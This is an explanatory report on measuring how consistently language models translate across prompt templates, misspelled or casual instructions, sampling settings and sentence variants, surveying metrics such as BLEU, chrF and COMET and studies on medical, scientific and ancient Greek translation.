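# Testing whether language models translate consistently across prompts and sentence structures

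## What it means for a model to translate consistently

A language model translates consistently when its translations stay equally good as the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. For example, one person might type "Translate this into German" above a sentence, while another types "German version of this please". Or two people might paste in the same statement, one in the active voice and one in the passive. If one person in either pair gets a worse translation than the other, the model has a reliability problem, even if it scores well on average.

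### Asking a model for a translation

The *source sentence* is the text to translate, and the *prompt* is the text around it that tells the model what to do. Researchers usually reuse a *prompt template*, a fixed instruction with slots for the two languages and the source sentence.

Prompt templates for translation can differ in both format and instructions. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, took four templates from systems that competed at the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual comparison of translation systems. One puts the instruction, input and response under separate headings. Another demands a very literal translation and forbids explanations. The other two are plain one-line requests, but one of them ends with the target language's name and a colon, so that a translation is the natural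 way to continue the text. As a sanity check, they added a fifth template with no instruction. It contains only the two language names, each followed by a colon, and the source sentence after the first.

Gain, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2025), in *Bridging the Linguistic Divide*, a survey of translation with language models, write the basic case as a function:

Ŷ = f(prompt, X)

Here X is the source sentence, f is the model with its learned parameters held fixed, and Ŷ is the translation. A prompt can also contain a few sample sentences with their translations, which the model can imitate. A tester can also vary the number, choice and order of these examples. The survey cites research in which a single poor example severely degraded the output, especially when it was the only example in the prompt.

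### What can change between two runs

The function has two inputs, the prompt and the source sentence, and a tester can change either. A *variant* is a changed version of one of these inputs, made to test whether the translation stays consistent. A *syntactic variant* is a source sentence put into another grammatical form with the same meaning, such as passive instead of active.

The model receives the two inputs as one stretch of text, so keeping them separate takes some care. Schmidtová and colleagues misspelled and reworded their templates before filling in the language names and the source sentence. Both therefore reached the model intact, and changes in the translation could not have come from errors added to the source. Adding typos throughout the finished text would have altered both inputs.

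Random sampling is the third source of variation, and it does not appear in the formula. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called *temperature* sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and a high temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. With sampling, the same prompt and source sentence can yield different translations.

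In *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 22 systems translate each source sentence ten times at a temperature of 0.5, using English and Chinese test data. They compared these translations with the single greedy translation from the same model. On their own measure of variety in wording, every system changed by at least 5 percent, and most changed by more than 10 percent. Scores for meaning mostly stayed within 10 points of the greedy result, though that is a generous margin for calling translations equivalent. When they raised the temperature in five of the models, the wording grew more varied and the meaning scores fell steadily.

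Testers often lower the temperature for this reason. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025), a comparison of multilingual models, used one fixed template and a temperature of 0.1. This design removes most of the randomness and all of the variation in prompts, so the results may not hold for other templates.

Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the sum. Servers process requests in batches, and the shape of the batch influences that order. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the sentence may then differ too. A translation can therefore depend on whether the server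 processed the request alone or with other requests.

Some current systems sample on purpose. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a pool of candidate translations for each piece of source text, then has language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote. Each run repeats both the sampling and the vote, so the output may change even when the prompt and source stay the same. With any system that samples, testers can conclude little from a difference between the outputs for two variants until they know how much the outputs differ between identical runs.

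### Output consistency and quality stability

"Consistent" can mean that the wording stays the same or that the translation stays equally good. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*, separated these ideas, calling one consistency and the other robustness. The terms used from here on are a little more explicit:

- *Output consistency* is how similar a model's translations are to one another when only a variant changes.
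- *Quality stability* is how little the quality score moves across variants, whether or not the wording changes.

Translation quality itself is how well a translation conveys its source and reads in the target language, as people or a metric score it.

A model can have either property without the other, as an invented example shows. The German sentence *Der Arzt hat das Kind nicht untersucht* means "The doctor did not examine the child." Suppose two models each translate it under two differently worded prompts.

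| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | The doctor did not examine the child. | The physician hasn't examined the child. |
| Model B | The doctor did not examine the child. | The doctor did examine the child. |

Model A has quality stability but not much output consistency, since half the words changed and both translations are right. Model B's two outputs are consistent because they differ by only one short word, but its quality is unstable because losing that word reverses the meaning. A third model that wrote "The doctor did examine the child" both times would score perfectly on both properties despite being wrong each time, so a tester also has to report the level of quality.

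"Consistent" has two other meanings that this report does not cover. Translators call a document consistent when it uses the same term for the same thing throughout. WMT26 (2026), this year's edition of the conference, has a separate terminology task for this. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call a model consistent when it gives the same answer to a question whichever language the user asks it in.

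### References and the three common metrics

Measuring quality stability requires a quality score for every output. Human scoring is slow and costly, so most tests rely on automatic metrics. These usually compare the model's output with a *reference translation*, a human translation of the same source sentence.

A sentence has many correct translations because languages do not match word for word, and translators choose among synonyms, word orders and constructions. Some source sentences are also ambiguous without their context. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) gives three human translations of one Chinese sentence about the army's obedience to the Party. One translator writes "a guide to action", another "the guiding principle" and the third "the practical guide". A metric that compares output with only one of these translations will mark down a model that writes another.

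**BLEU** counts shared word sequences. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it computes the share of the output's sequences that also occur in a reference. Each word in the reference can serve only as many times as it appears there. Papineni and colleagues illustrate the rule with an output that consists of "the" seven times over: against "The cat is on the mat" it scores 2/7 for single words, where naive counting would give 7/7. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four shares, p₁ to p₄, and multiplies it by a penalty for outputs that are too short:

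BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼, where BP = min(1, e^(1 − r/c))

The letters r and c stand for the lengths of the reference and of the output, summed over the whole test set.

This kind of counting can score a mistranslation above a correct translation. If the reference is "The doctor did not examine the child", the mistranslation "The doctor did examine the child" matches it on all six words and four of five word pairs. The correct "The physician hasn't examined the child" matches on only three of six words and one of five pairs. Papineni and colleagues knew that scores for individual sentences would differ from human judgments, and they designed BLEU for averages over a whole test set, where they expected chance differences in phrasing to cancel out between systems. A score of 1 is unrealistic even for a human translator. On about 500 sentences, one scored 0.3468 against four references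 and 0.2571 against two, which also shows that BLEU scores are comparable only when the references are the same.

**chrF**, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015, counts shared sequences of characters. Schmidtová and colleagues used sequences of up to six characters. The score combines the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. chrF gives "examined" most of the credit for matching "examine", where BLEU gives none, which is an advantage in languages whose words take many endings. It still gives almost no credit for "physician" when the reference has "doctor".

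**COMET** is a family of neural networks that learn to predict human ratings of translations. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) starts from a multilingual language model that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its content. In the main design, the network converts the source sentence, the output and the reference separately, then computes how the output's numbers differ from those of the other two. Another layer turns these comparisons into one score, and training adjusts the network until its scores come close to the human ones. Because the numbers represent content more than spelling, "physician" can count as nearly the same as "doctor".

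Rei and colleagues tested metrics on pairs of translations that human raters had given clearly different scores. For English to German, their correlation figures imply that a COMET version trained on professional error annotations agreed with the raters on about 70 pairs in 100, chrF on about 66 and BLEU on about 62. Guessing would give 50. All three metrics therefore provided some information about the quality of a single sentence's translation, but none was reliable at that level. The ratings and models date from 2020 and newer versions of COMET exist, so these figures are a rough guide.

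COMET can also misjudge translations. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark covering 30 languages, lists it with BLEU and chrF among the metrics that penalize valid paraphrases. Schmidtová and colleagues warn that it may give a high score to *off-target output*, a response in the wrong language, such as Russian when the prompt asked for Ukrainian. They reported chrF alongside COMET partly because COMET is known to be less reliable on unusual translations.

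A tester can also measure output consistency with a metric of this kind by using one of the model's outputs in place of the reference. Niu and colleagues did this with BLEU.

### How the prompt entered the question

For most of the history of machine translation, dedicated systems had no prompt to vary. Whether they used hand-written rules, statistics over bilingual text or neural networks, they took only a source sentence and sometimes a language label, so testing their reliability meant changing the source. Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk did this in 2018 with artificial and natural typing errors. Niu and colleagues later gave an example in which one wrong letter made a neural system translate a Finnish sentence into nonsense.

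With language models, the instruction can vary too. Rachel Bawden and François Yvon reported in 2023 that the translation performance of BLOOM, a large multilingual model, depended considerably on the prompt. Schmidtová and colleagues then compared the effects of prompt choice and of the mistakes people make when typing prompts, across six models and three language pairs. The choice of template affected quality more than most realistic errors did. The best template for one model could also be the worst for another, so a tester cannot rely on one good prompt for every model.

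Translation evaluations have begun to include more varied prompts. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (2026) argues that the usual set-up, one source language into one target language, suits dedicated translation systems but misses part of how people use language models. Its experiments include prompts that cover a family of target languages, which worked reliably for stronger models but sometimes failed badly for smaller ones. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced in March that the main translation task would include additional instructions on how to translate the text. Since April, researchers who contribute special-purpose test sets to WMT26 have also been able to specify the prompt.

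## Why a high average score does not show reliability

Suppose a tester gives two models the same source sentences under four prompts that ask for the same thing. Scores run from 0 to 1, and anything under 0.7 means a poor translation.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

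Both models average 0.85, but a user who types prompt 4 gets good translations from model A and poor ones from model B. Testing only one prompt would be even more misleading, because model B scores 0.10 higher than model A with prompt 1 and 0.24 lower with prompt 4.

### How much room an average leaves

A very high average over prompts rules out a very low score on any one prompt, but a somewhat lower average does not. With four prompts and a top score of 1, an average of 0.98 means the scores fall short of perfect by 0.08 in total, so no prompt can score below 0.92. With an average of 0.85, the total shortfall is 0.60, so one prompt could score as low as 0.40 if the other three score 1.

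However, each score in the table is an average over many source sentences, so even a model that scores 0.98 on a test set of 1,000 sentences could score zero on 20 of them if the rest are perfect. Model B's 0.62 could come from mediocre translations throughout, or from scoring 0.93 on two thirds of the sentences and zero on the other third because it answered in the wrong language. In the second case the model may only need a clearer instruction, but in the first it probably needs replacing.

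An average score also does not show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time it is run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with the same accuracy. One fails on the same identifiable tasks every time, and the other fails on a different set in each run. Developers can debug the first or avoid using it for the tasks it fails, but they can do neither with the second. The paper is about agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, but the same distinction holds between a model that always mistranslates legal terms and one that makes translation errors at random.

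### Why the weak prompt matters

Researchers usually evaluate models with well-crafted prompts in standard English. Schmidtová and colleagues point out that users rarely tune their prompts and many write in a second language or in a hurry. The average in the table also assumes that all four prompts are equally common. If nine users in ten typed prompt 4, the typical score for model B would be about 0.65. The same people may also use the weak prompt repeatedly, since phrasing varies with dialect, cultural background and command of the language.

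A high average can also hide harm, because a good translation for one person does not make up for a dangerous one given to another. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* that miscommunication when patients leave an emergency department can lead to medication errors and unnecessary return visits. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025), professional translators scored 148 sections of discharge instructions in each of four languages, without knowing whether AI or a person had translated them. They found errors that could affect a patient's care in 7 percent of the AI-translated sections in Spanish, 41 percent in Vietnamese, 52 percent in Simplified Chinese and 92 percent in Somali. The pooled rate of 48 percent greatly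 overstates the error rate for Spanish and understates it for Somali. These differences are between languages rather than prompts, but averaging hides both kinds in the same way.

*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a small pilot study, supports the Spanish result. It found the translations of one model, Claude Sonnet, clinically acceptable, with one case flagged for regional differences in vocabulary. So the danger depends heavily on the language and the text. Rabanser and colleagues exclude rare, serious failures from their overall reliability score and report them separately, because a system that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent would otherwise score very well.

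Software that uses translations also needs output in a predictable form. A program that fills in a web page or a subtitle file may paste in a line such as "Here is your translation:", which a human reader would skip. Schmidtová and colleagues found that errors in the prompt mainly caused this kind of trouble. The models added stray text or answered in the wrong language more often, while their underlying ability to translate held up fairly well. Most of the models also tended to copy pieces of the template with separate headings into their answers, even when the template contained no errors. An extra line that stops a program from working might lower a quality score by only a few points.

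Finally, instability may mean that a model learned a skill only for certain wordings. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, looked for this in GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They had the model paraphrase the questions itself, so that both wordings should mean the same thing to it. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, its answers to the original and the paraphrase agreed only 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent when it received the same question twice. The researchers concluded that the model's understanding depended on the form of the question.

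That conclusion is slightly too strong, at least for these questions. The model answered fewer than 38 percent of them correctly, so it may have been switching between names it only partly remembered. In translation, too, a model can have a skill that it doesn't show with a particular prompt. *AfriScience-MT* (2026), which tests the translation of scientific texts for African languages, reports that the chrF score of TranslateGemma-12B, a specialized translation model, fell from 32.9 to 12.2 out of 100 when a template with ten sample translations replaced a plain prompt. The output was fluent but in the wrong language. The paper attributes the drop to the prompt format, since the same model was the strongest open system on whole documents, where the prompt was simpler. Instability is therefore a good reason to doubt that a score will hold for new wordings, but its cause needs a separate investigation.

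### Stable averages and unstable answers

In the invented example, looking at each prompt separately reveals model B's weakness. But separate scores can still hide inconsistency, because a model can get the same score under two wordings while succeeding on different items. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in question answering in *Same Question, Different Answers*, but they did not test translation.

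The study took questions from four datasets, two factual and two mathematical, and used a language model to write several paraphrases of each question. It discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, then any that failed either of two automatic checks for equal meaning. People reviewed about 1,250 pairs of original and paraphrased questions and agreed with the automatic checks 92 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. Thirteen models then answered every version, using greedy decoding or its equivalent so that random sampling could not explain differences in a model's answers across versions.

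Average accuracy over the paraphrases was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, but the individual answers were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, one of the smaller models, Qwen-3 1.7B, answered 65 of 385 questions correctly in their original wording. When Faghih and colleagues scored each question by the model's most frequent result across all wordings of that question, the total was again 65. Their percentages imply that only 43 questions counted as correct under both methods, so the model had lost 22 and gained 22 others.

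They also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in at least one wording and those it answered correctly in every wording. The table gives some of their TruthfulQA results, in percent. "With reasoning" means the model wrote out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

| | Original wording | Average over wordings | At least one wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
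| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 75.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B with reasoning | 81.8 | 80.3 | 87.6 | 69.8 |

For GPT-4.1, the gap between the last two columns is 27 points, so on more than a quarter of the questions, whether a user got a correct answer depended on the phrasing. Reasoning narrowed the gap for Qwen-3 32B from 31 points to 18, although the two rows cover somewhat different sets of questions. Much stronger models have come out since, and their gaps may well be smaller.

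The last column requires a model to succeed on every wording, which gets harder with each wording added. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of success on each wording would get all nine right on only 63 percent of questions. Two models are therefore comparable on this measure only if the tester used the same number of wordings for both. Mistakes by the automatic graders can also lower the figure.

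These percentages don't apply to translation. Faghih and colleagues could label each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, while a translation can be partly right, and two different translations can both be fully right. But gains and losses can cancel in an average of translation scores too, so a tester who compares two prompts should look at how each sentence's score changed as well as at the two averages.

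### A few bad passages among many good ones

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each translate 20 passages by Galen, a second-century Greek physician, for a total of 60 translations. Half the passages came from *On Mixtures*, an expository work that already had two English translations. The other half came from a work on compound drugs that nobody had translated into English.

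Specialists marked the errors in each translation without knowing which model had produced it. They graded each error by severity and computed a score:

score = 100 − 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / words

Each name in the brackets is the number of errors of that kind, and "words" is the length of the passage. *On Mixtures* averaged 95.2 and the drug text 79.9. Most of the drug passages were translated well and two very badly, so the drug text's average makes the work look fairly weak throughout. On one of those two passages, ChatGPT scored 0, Claude 21.8 and Gemini 65.8. Without those two passages, the drug text averages 91.4.

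Even a single passage's score can hide a serious mistake. In a 300-word translation, one critical error lowers the score by about 8 points, so an otherwise flawless translation would score about 92, above the study's pass mark of 87. Zainaldin and colleagues therefore added a stricter rule for readers who can't check the Greek: any critical error fails the passage. This lowered the number of passes from 29 to 26 out of 30 for *On Mixtures*, and from 19 to 13 out of 30 for the drug text. When they excluded the three hardest drug passages, the average for the rest came within about 2 points of the average for *On Mixtures*. But only 62 percent of these translations passed under the strict rule, compared with 87 percent for *On Mixtures*. Pass rates are therefore more useful than averages for someone who can't read Greek.

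An automatic metric would not have detected most of this. The specialists' scores averaged 57 points lower on the two worst passages than on the rest of the drug text, while COMET scores were only about 5 points lower (72.5 versus 77.3). The ChatGPT translation that the specialists scored 0 had a COMET score of 73.3.

The study shows that translation quality varied across passages, but this is only one part of reliability. Zainaldin and colleagues used a single fixed prompt and did not repeat the runs, so their results cannot show whether another instruction would have helped or whether the models would fail on the same passages again. Bad luck in one run is an unlikely explanation, since all three models did badly on the same two passages. Vocabulary is a better explanation, because more than 40 percent of the distinct words in each of these passages were rare in, or missing from, a large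 collection of ancient Greek texts, compared with less than 25 percent in every other passage.

### Objections

A model can be consistently wrong, like the one that wrote "The doctor did examine the child" under both prompts. Measuring consistency therefore can't replace measuring quality, but that doesn't justify reporting only the average, because a tester can report both. Consistent failures are also easier to work around than erratic ones, since users can learn to expect them. If the link between errors and rare vocabulary holds beyond 20 passages of Galen, a scholar could count the rare words in a text beforehand and send the difficult parts to a human translator.

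**Better models may make the problem disappear.** A model that translates perfectly under every prompt is also perfectly consistent, so a tester would learn nothing new from measuring its reliability separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but argue that current models are far from perfect. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose a good deal, though the newest models handled reworded instructions somewhat better. They tested the models as agents on long tasks with many steps. Ordinary translation between two widely used languages may be much closer to perfect, so a tester might find little instability there. The Somali and Galen results suggest that translation of harder languages and texts was still far from perfect when those studies were done.

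A user with one good prompt may not care how a model performs on others. A company that sends every document through prompt 1 should choose model B, which scores 0.95 there against 0.85 for model A, whatever model B scores on prompt 4. But the company has to find that prompt first, and because the best template differs between models, it may have to search again when it switches models. A fixed prompt also doesn't prevent scores from varying with the source sentence. Zainaldin and colleagues used the same prompt throughout, and their scores still ranged from 0 to 100.

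**Users sometimes want variety.** Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. A translator may likewise want several versions of a slogan to choose from. Users may also change a prompt to get a different translation. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), models translate English text with and without an instruction about tone, style and context, and a language model checks the result against the instruction. A model that ignored the instruction and gave the same translation both times would have high output consistency but fail the task. The pilot study of Spanish hospital instructions suggests adding the patient's nationality or dialect to the prompt so that the wording changes to suit the reader.

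This objection limits what a tester can demand. Requiring identical wording makes sense for some software but not for most human readers, and a prompt that asks for a formal letter shouldn't be treated as a variant of one that asks for a casual message. Before running any tests, the tester has to decide which changes to the input should make no difference. The tester can still reasonably expect quality to stay stable across those changes, even from a model whose users enjoy variety, because none of the versions those users choose from should be a bad translation.

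## Varying the instruction

What a tester can learn from varying the prompt depends on where the wordings come from. Templates from published systems show how a model performs when a specialist writes the instruction, while wordings from ordinary users show how it performs for most people.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Template from a real system | A request under the heading "### Instruction:" | Whether one model beats another only because the template suits it |
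| Minimal template | "English:", the source sentence, "German:" | Whether the model translates without an instruction |
| Casual or simplified wording | "German version of this pls" | Whether people who write in a hurry or in a second language get worse translations |
| Misspelled prompt | "Tranzlate thees from English to German" | How much spelling mistakes matter |
| Prompt in another language | "Traduce del italiano al español europeo" | Whether users need to write in English |
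| Prompt with examples | Five sentences with their translations, then the new sentence | Whether the model fails because it misunderstands the expected format |
| Detailed prompt | A request that names the publisher, the readers and the style | Whether context improves the translation |

It helps to change one thing at a time. If a tester replaces a correct English request with a misspelled Spanish one, a drop in quality could come from either the spelling or the language.

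Researchers often look for a prompt that works and drop the others. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) began their comparison of 15 models with a published template, but some models surrounded their translations with explanations. They wrote two more templates, tried all three, counted the messy outputs with a rule-based program and by hand, and kept the template that gave the cleanest translations. This prevented stray text from distorting the scores they wanted to explain, but the results describe the models under a favorable prompt. A reliability test should keep the template that caused trouble, because a user might type something like it.

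### Spelling mistakes and casual wording

Schmidtová and colleagues measured how much users' mistakes in prompts affect translation. They altered the four templates from WMT systems and left the minimal one unchanged because it has no instruction to misspell. Six models translated 500 passages in each of three language pairs: Czech to Ukrainian, English to German and English to Chinese. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models (ones that anyone can download) with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, EuroLLM and TowerInstruct. All six are older or much smaller than today's best models, which may handle such mistakes better.

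The researchers created seven kinds of error. The table's last column gives the correlation between translation quality and the altered prompt's similarity to the original, averaged over models, languages and the four templates.

| Kind of error | How they made it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random typos | Swapped, dropped, doubled or replaced letters at random | 0.77 |
| Phonetic spelling | Had a language model imitate beginners who spell English by ear | 0.75 |
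| "Lazy user" | Combined casual wording with common misspellings | 0.65 |
| Common misspellings | Imitated the mistakes in a study of how people misspell English | 0.49 |
| Second-language writer | Combined simplified phrasing with common misspellings | 0.44 |
| Casual wording | Shortened the request and made it informal | 0.44 |
| Simplified phrasing | Imitated beginning and intermediate learners | 0.18 |
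| All kinds together | | 0.53 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that quality falls in a straight line as the prompt moves away from the original. Zero would mean no such trend, and a negative number would mean that quality tends to rise.

To get these figures, the researchers first made each kind of error at several strengths. For common misspellings, they raised the chance of an error on each letter from 0 to 40 percent in ten steps and produced 20 prompts at each step. For casual and simplified wording, they had a language model write versions at two levels and removed the implausible ones by hand.

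No level of casual wording obviously corresponds to a 20 percent chance of misspelling, so the researchers needed a common scale for how much each prompt had changed. They compared each altered prompt with its original using chrF and a small neural network that compares meanings. Then they grouped prompts by similarity and drew one at random from the group for each source passage, so that the result would not depend on a single odd prompt.

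The correlations measure how regularly quality falls, not how far. If a score slipped from 0.80 to 0.79 in perfectly even steps, the correlation would be 1, though no user would notice the difference. The correlations of 0.49 for common misspellings and 0.18 for simplified phrasing therefore don't show that misspellings do nearly three times as much damage. Random typos also ranged up to an error on every letter, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation. This weakens the researchers' suggestion that models handle realistic errors better because they saw such errors in training.

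The averages also hide large differences between templates. The 0.18 for simplified phrasing is the average of correlations of 0.51, 0.59 and 0.30 on three templates and −0.67 on the fourth, a plain one-line request. Simpler phrasing went with worse translations on the first three templates and better ones on the fourth, perhaps because the fourth template's original wording worked poorly. A tester who saw only the average might conclude that simplified phrasing makes no difference.

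Common misspellings had no measurable effect (correlation −0.01) on the template that ends with the target language's name and a colon. This may be because it contains the whole minimal template after its instruction. Even if the instruction is unreadable, the prompt still contains "English:", the source text and "German:", which is enough for the model to continue with a translation. Schmidtová and colleagues instead attribute the result to the template's short length, since misspelling a few words causes little confusion when the language names and source text are intact. That explanation is less likely, because the plain one-line request is just as short and its correlation was 0.67.

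### Choosing a template for a model

Template choice mattered more than most of these errors did, and the best template depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini tended to do well with the template that used separate headings, which the other models copied into their answers. The plain one-line request worked best for EuroLLM and Qwen2.5 but made Gemini answer in the wrong language more often.

A tester who used only the template with headings would therefore overrate GPT-4o-mini relative to the other five models, and couldn't tell why from the scores. An easy way to check for this is to run a second template that differs in format, not just by a synonym or two.

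The minimal template gave reasonable translations, though the best templates with an instruction gave better ones. But a good template containing many errors could do worse than the minimal one. A tester can use the minimal template as a baseline. If a longer instruction scores below it, the instruction is making the translations worse.

### What changed when scores fell

To find out why scores fell, Schmidtová and colleagues read some of the lowest-scoring outputs and, for each language pair, the translations of ten source passages in every setting. Each model's translations stayed fairly similar regardless of the errors in the prompt. Most of the scores fell because the outputs contained stray text, such as the name of the target language, a repeat of the source sentence or a paraphrase of the prompt.

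Gemini often offered several versions of a translation or gave the Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters, which a reader might find welcome. It did this even when the prompt had no errors, but it explained its word choices more often as the errors increased.

GPT-4o-mini added less text than Gemini and varied its translations more, so a lower score was more likely to mean a worse translation. A program that extracts the translation might be enough to fix a drop in Gemini's score, while GPT-4o-mini might need a better prompt. A tester has to read some of the outputs to know which fix applies.

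The researchers also tried prompts that people could hardly read. In one of them, "Translate this from" became "Reaajaky fgo trormm". Some models asked for clarification, and Llama tried to decode one such prompt as a cipher. But the models frequently produced a valid translation even when each letter had a 70 percent or higher chance of error, which left only the language names and the source text legible.

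Schmidtová and colleagues infer that if a model can't do a task with a handful of prompts, further work on the prompt is unlikely to help. Their experiment doesn't quite support this. It shows that a model able to translate can often recognize the task from a bad prompt, but not whether a model that fails with several reasonable prompts lacks the ability.

All these results are limited to instructions in English and to imitated errors rather than mistakes collected from real users. The researchers imitated errors because real examples are hard to find and because doing so let them control how many errors each prompt contained.

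They also misspelled the prompts for a language model that scored translations. Its agreement with human rankings of translation systems fell slightly as the errors increased, with an average correlation of 0.43. Anyone who uses a language model as a judge therefore has to keep the judge's prompt fixed as well as the translation prompt.

### Templates compared with examples

Adding sample translations to a prompt takes more work than rewording it, so it is useful to know which matters more. *AfriScience-MT* varied both the wording and the sample translations, using scientific texts in English and six African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Luganda, Northern Sotho, Yorùbá and isiZulu. It tested two much newer models than Schmidtová and colleagues did, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though stronger ones have come out since.

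The table shows average COMET scores for translation from English, using a version of COMET trained with human ratings for African languages. The third column averages the scores from three templates.

| | Plain prompt | Plain prompt, 5 examples | Templates, no examples | Template, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 54.6 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |

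Adding five examples to the plain prompt improved scores by 2 points or slightly more. Switching to the templates, without examples, improved them by 6 points for GPT-5.4 and 13 for Gemini, and adding ten examples to a template gave no further improvement. GPT-5.4 scores 7 points higher than Gemini with the plain prompt, but the two are equal with a template. Recent models can still depend heavily on the prompt, at least for languages that are hard for them.

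Two older open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, followed the same pattern on COMET. Averaged over both translation directions, adding five examples to the plain prompt raised their scores by at most 0.3 points. Switching to the template with ten examples raised them by about 12 points, of which at most 1.5 came from using ten examples instead of five.

On chrF, however, the examples mattered more than the template. For Llama 3, adding five examples to the plain prompt raised the score by 3.7 points, while switching to the template with the same number of examples added only 0.7. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the five examples raised chrF from 44.1 to 54.5, and the template with ten examples raised it only to 55.0. The claim that templates matter more than examples holds for COMET but not for chrF, so a tester who reports only one metric could reach the wrong conclusion.

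The template with ten examples made TranslateGemma-12B, a translation model, answer in the wrong language. The examples alone don't explain this, because adding five examples to the plain prompt had raised the model's chrF from 32.9 to 36.1. Specialized training may have tuned the model to requests in a particular form, though the experiment did not test this directly.

Its COMET score rose by about 8 points as its chrF fell sharply. Someone who relied on COMET would have chosen the prompt that made the model answer fluently in the wrong language. Two other open models showed the same divergence. AfriqueLlama-8B, for example, fell from 29.0 to 7.3 on chrF while gaining almost 10 points on COMET.

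*AfriScience-MT* used this template for every model to make the comparison of single sentences fair, but chose it by testing six other models, not including TranslateGemma. A shared prompt is unfair if it suits only some of the models. One solution is to report each model's score on both a shared template and its own best template, with separate sentences for choosing the best template and for the final test.

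### What examples teach a model

Examples in a prompt may help by showing vocabulary and style, or just by showing what an answer should look like. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* offers some evidence for the second explanation. It tested three models small enough for a home computer on 1,012 English sentences, with either five examples or none.

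For French, random examples raised the BLEU score of one model, Mistral, from 26.8 to 37.2 out of 100. Choosing examples that resembled the source sentence gave almost the same result, 37.2 or 37.4 depending on the method. If the examples had helped mainly by supplying vocabulary, the similar ones should have done better.

The same study also had models translate each sentence into five languages at once and return the results in JSON, a data format with a labeled slot for each translation. Mistral scored 37.2 for French this way without any examples. It could evidently translate that well already, but the plain prompt had lowered its score. The model may have been adding text around its translations. Because extra words lower BLEU directly, this would also explain why BLEU changed far more than chrF++, a close relative of chrF.

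Examples did not help every model. The smallest, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, had its Portuguese score fall from 38.9 to 37.2 when the prompt included five random examples. The examples gave this small model more text to process, and it may not have needed them to follow the format.

If adding random examples to the prompt raises a score sharply, the model probably misunderstood what kind of answer to give, and a clearer instruction may work just as well. If only closely related examples help, the model more likely lacks vocabulary or knowledge of the subject.

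### Prompts in other languages

Most of these tests used English instructions, even though many users would rather write in their own language. Two studies of recent models compared instructions across languages and reached different conclusions.

In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models*, Lai and Li (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese. They wrote each of four kinds of prompt in Chinese, Spanish and English, which gave 48 translations. Two professionals marked the errors in each translation and then agreed on a single list. The translations averaged 8.20 out of 10 with Chinese prompts and 8.33 with either Spanish or English ones, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

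Bove, Di Cataldo and Maestroni, in *Evaluating the Effect of Prompt Language on LLM-based Translation*, did find a difference. They had GPT-5.1 translate 40 advertising and medical texts between Spanish and Italian, with prompts in English and in the target language. One prompt only asked for a translation. Another began by telling the model it was an expert translator, and a detailed one described the text's purpose, publisher, readers, date and style.

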